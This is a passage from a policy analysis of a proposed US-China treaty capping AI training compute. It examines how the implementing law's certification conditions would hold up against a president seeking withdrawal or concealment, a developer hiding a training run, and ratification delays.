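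More frequent certificates also produce more false alarms. With four certificates a year, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year of full compliance is about 19 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single annual certificate. Over five years of quarterly certificates, the chance rises to about 64 percent. Both governments should expect such alarms and agree beforehand on how to resolve them.

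### A President who wants to leave

Donald Trump could refuse to certify the Iran agreement because the law made certification depend on his opinion of the bargain. The model certificate does not depend on the President's opinion, so a President who disliked the treaty would need the Director to find that China had broken a specific rule, and even then only chip sales would stop. He could appoint a Director willing to invent a violation, but the annex would have to name the site and the date, and any agency that disagreed could attach its dissent.

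The five conditions would not stop the President from giving twelve months' notice of withdrawal under the treaty. Congress would receive about four more certificates during that year. If they showed that China was complying, he would have to defend leaving on other grounds. If he gave notice in the last year of his term, his successor could cancel it, since the Vienna Convention lets a country revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect. The long notice period would slow the American response to a third country that was catching up, which is why Finke prefers four months.

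If the law did not expire with the treaty, it would keep American companies under the cap until Congress repealed it. Congress would probably do so soon, because few members would want to restrict American companies once Chinese developers were free to train larger models.

### A President who wants to overlook cheating

Suppose inspectors find 3,000 registered chips missing from a Chinese data centre while the President is trying to extend the current trade truce, which lasts until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times. Ronald Reagan could certify Pakistan because the legal test was whether it possessed a bomb, which was hard to establish. Under these conditions, the President would have to report the missing chips within seven days, and the Director would have to list them in the annex. The President could waive the penalty for 60 days, but would have to explain why in writing.

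The President would do better to stop the inspectors from finding anything. The certificate covers "every site they asked to visit", so it would be true even if he had told them to ask for none, and the draft therefore fails this test. A better version would have inspectors choose at least ten sites by lot every 90 days, and would make the annex list any other site that an intelligence agency wanted them to visit. A President could still discourage the agencies from looking, but to hide a suspected site, somebody would have to leave it off a list that other officials could check.

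He could also dismiss a candid Director. Senators could not tell directly whether the replacement was ignoring alarms, but they would have a clue if the annexes had to list every alarm and how officials resolved it. On the assumptions above, even with full compliance, the chance of no alarms in five years (20 certificates) is only about 36 percent. A record that clean would be a good reason to question the Director under oath.

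### A developer that conceals a run

An American developer trying to break the cap would struggle to hide 50,000 chips, because sellers keep records and the law would let officials compare those records with the register. It might instead disguise the training as ordinary work at a declared site. The power-meter results suggest that inspectors would often catch this, but those results come from researchers' tests, which did not involve a company with months to prepare.

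If the developer succeeded for 58 days, the head of CAISI could honestly certify that he had no evidence of a violation. The annex would show which records his staff had searched, so senators could at least judge how thorough the search had been. An employee might report the run. The draft treaty protects people who do this and cancels any contract that forbids it, and the American law should do the same.

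Once the government learned of the run, the treaty would require it to stop the training and report the run, and the President would have to tell Congress within seven days. An order to stop achieves little if the developer has already finished training. The law therefore needs to let officials take control of the model's weights, though they could never be sure the company had not kept a copy. It should also set a penalty larger than the company's expected profit from the model. Under the draft treaty, the council could require a violator to give up AI hardware, which might deter a developer more than a fine.

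The hardest case is a training run hidden in China with the government's help. The five conditions would not stop it, and the certificates might not reveal it until the model was in use. The conditions would help mainly before the treaty took effect, when the Director told senators how likely the United States was to miss such a run. The senators could then vote against the treaty or ask for more inspectors.

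### Whether the conditions would sink the agreement

The implementing law could delay the treaty for years, as happened with the nuclear inspection protocol. If capability doubled every four months, a three-year delay would allow nine doublings, or about 500-fold growth, and the treaty could be out of date before either country ratified it. Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring gets harder the longer AI advances before an agreement takes effect, and might become impossible.

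The condition would also give opponents a second chance to block the treaty. Even after the Senate approved the treaty, 41 senators could filibuster the law, or the House could refuse to pass it. Companies that did not want to attack a popular treaty openly could lobby quietly to delay the bill. Beijing might conclude that Washington was using the condition to avoid joining without openly refusing.

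The best reply is that without the law the President could not make American companies obey the cap, so joining early would mean making a promise he could not keep, and China would notice. The delay would keep American inspectors out of Chinese data centres, but China is unlikely to admit them anyway while its own inspectors have no right to enter American ones.

Congress could avoid most of the delay by drafting the law during the negotiations and passing it together with the treaty, or by approving both in a single statute. The two governments could also promise to respect the cap while they waited. The United States observed the main limits of SALT II until 1986, although the Senate never approved it. An interim promise on AI would be harder to keep because it would depend on companies cooperating voluntarily, whereas the government owned the weapons that SALT II limited.

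The other four conditions should not hold up ratification. The detection condition requires the Director to give a probability but sets no minimum, unlike the certificate of high confidence that would have kept the United States out of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A low figure might persuade some senators to vote no, but they would have a good reason. If supporters had to make concessions to save the treaty, they could accept certificates every six months or a higher threshold for reporting incidents. They should give up the law last, because officials would need its powers to learn most of what they had to certify about American companies.
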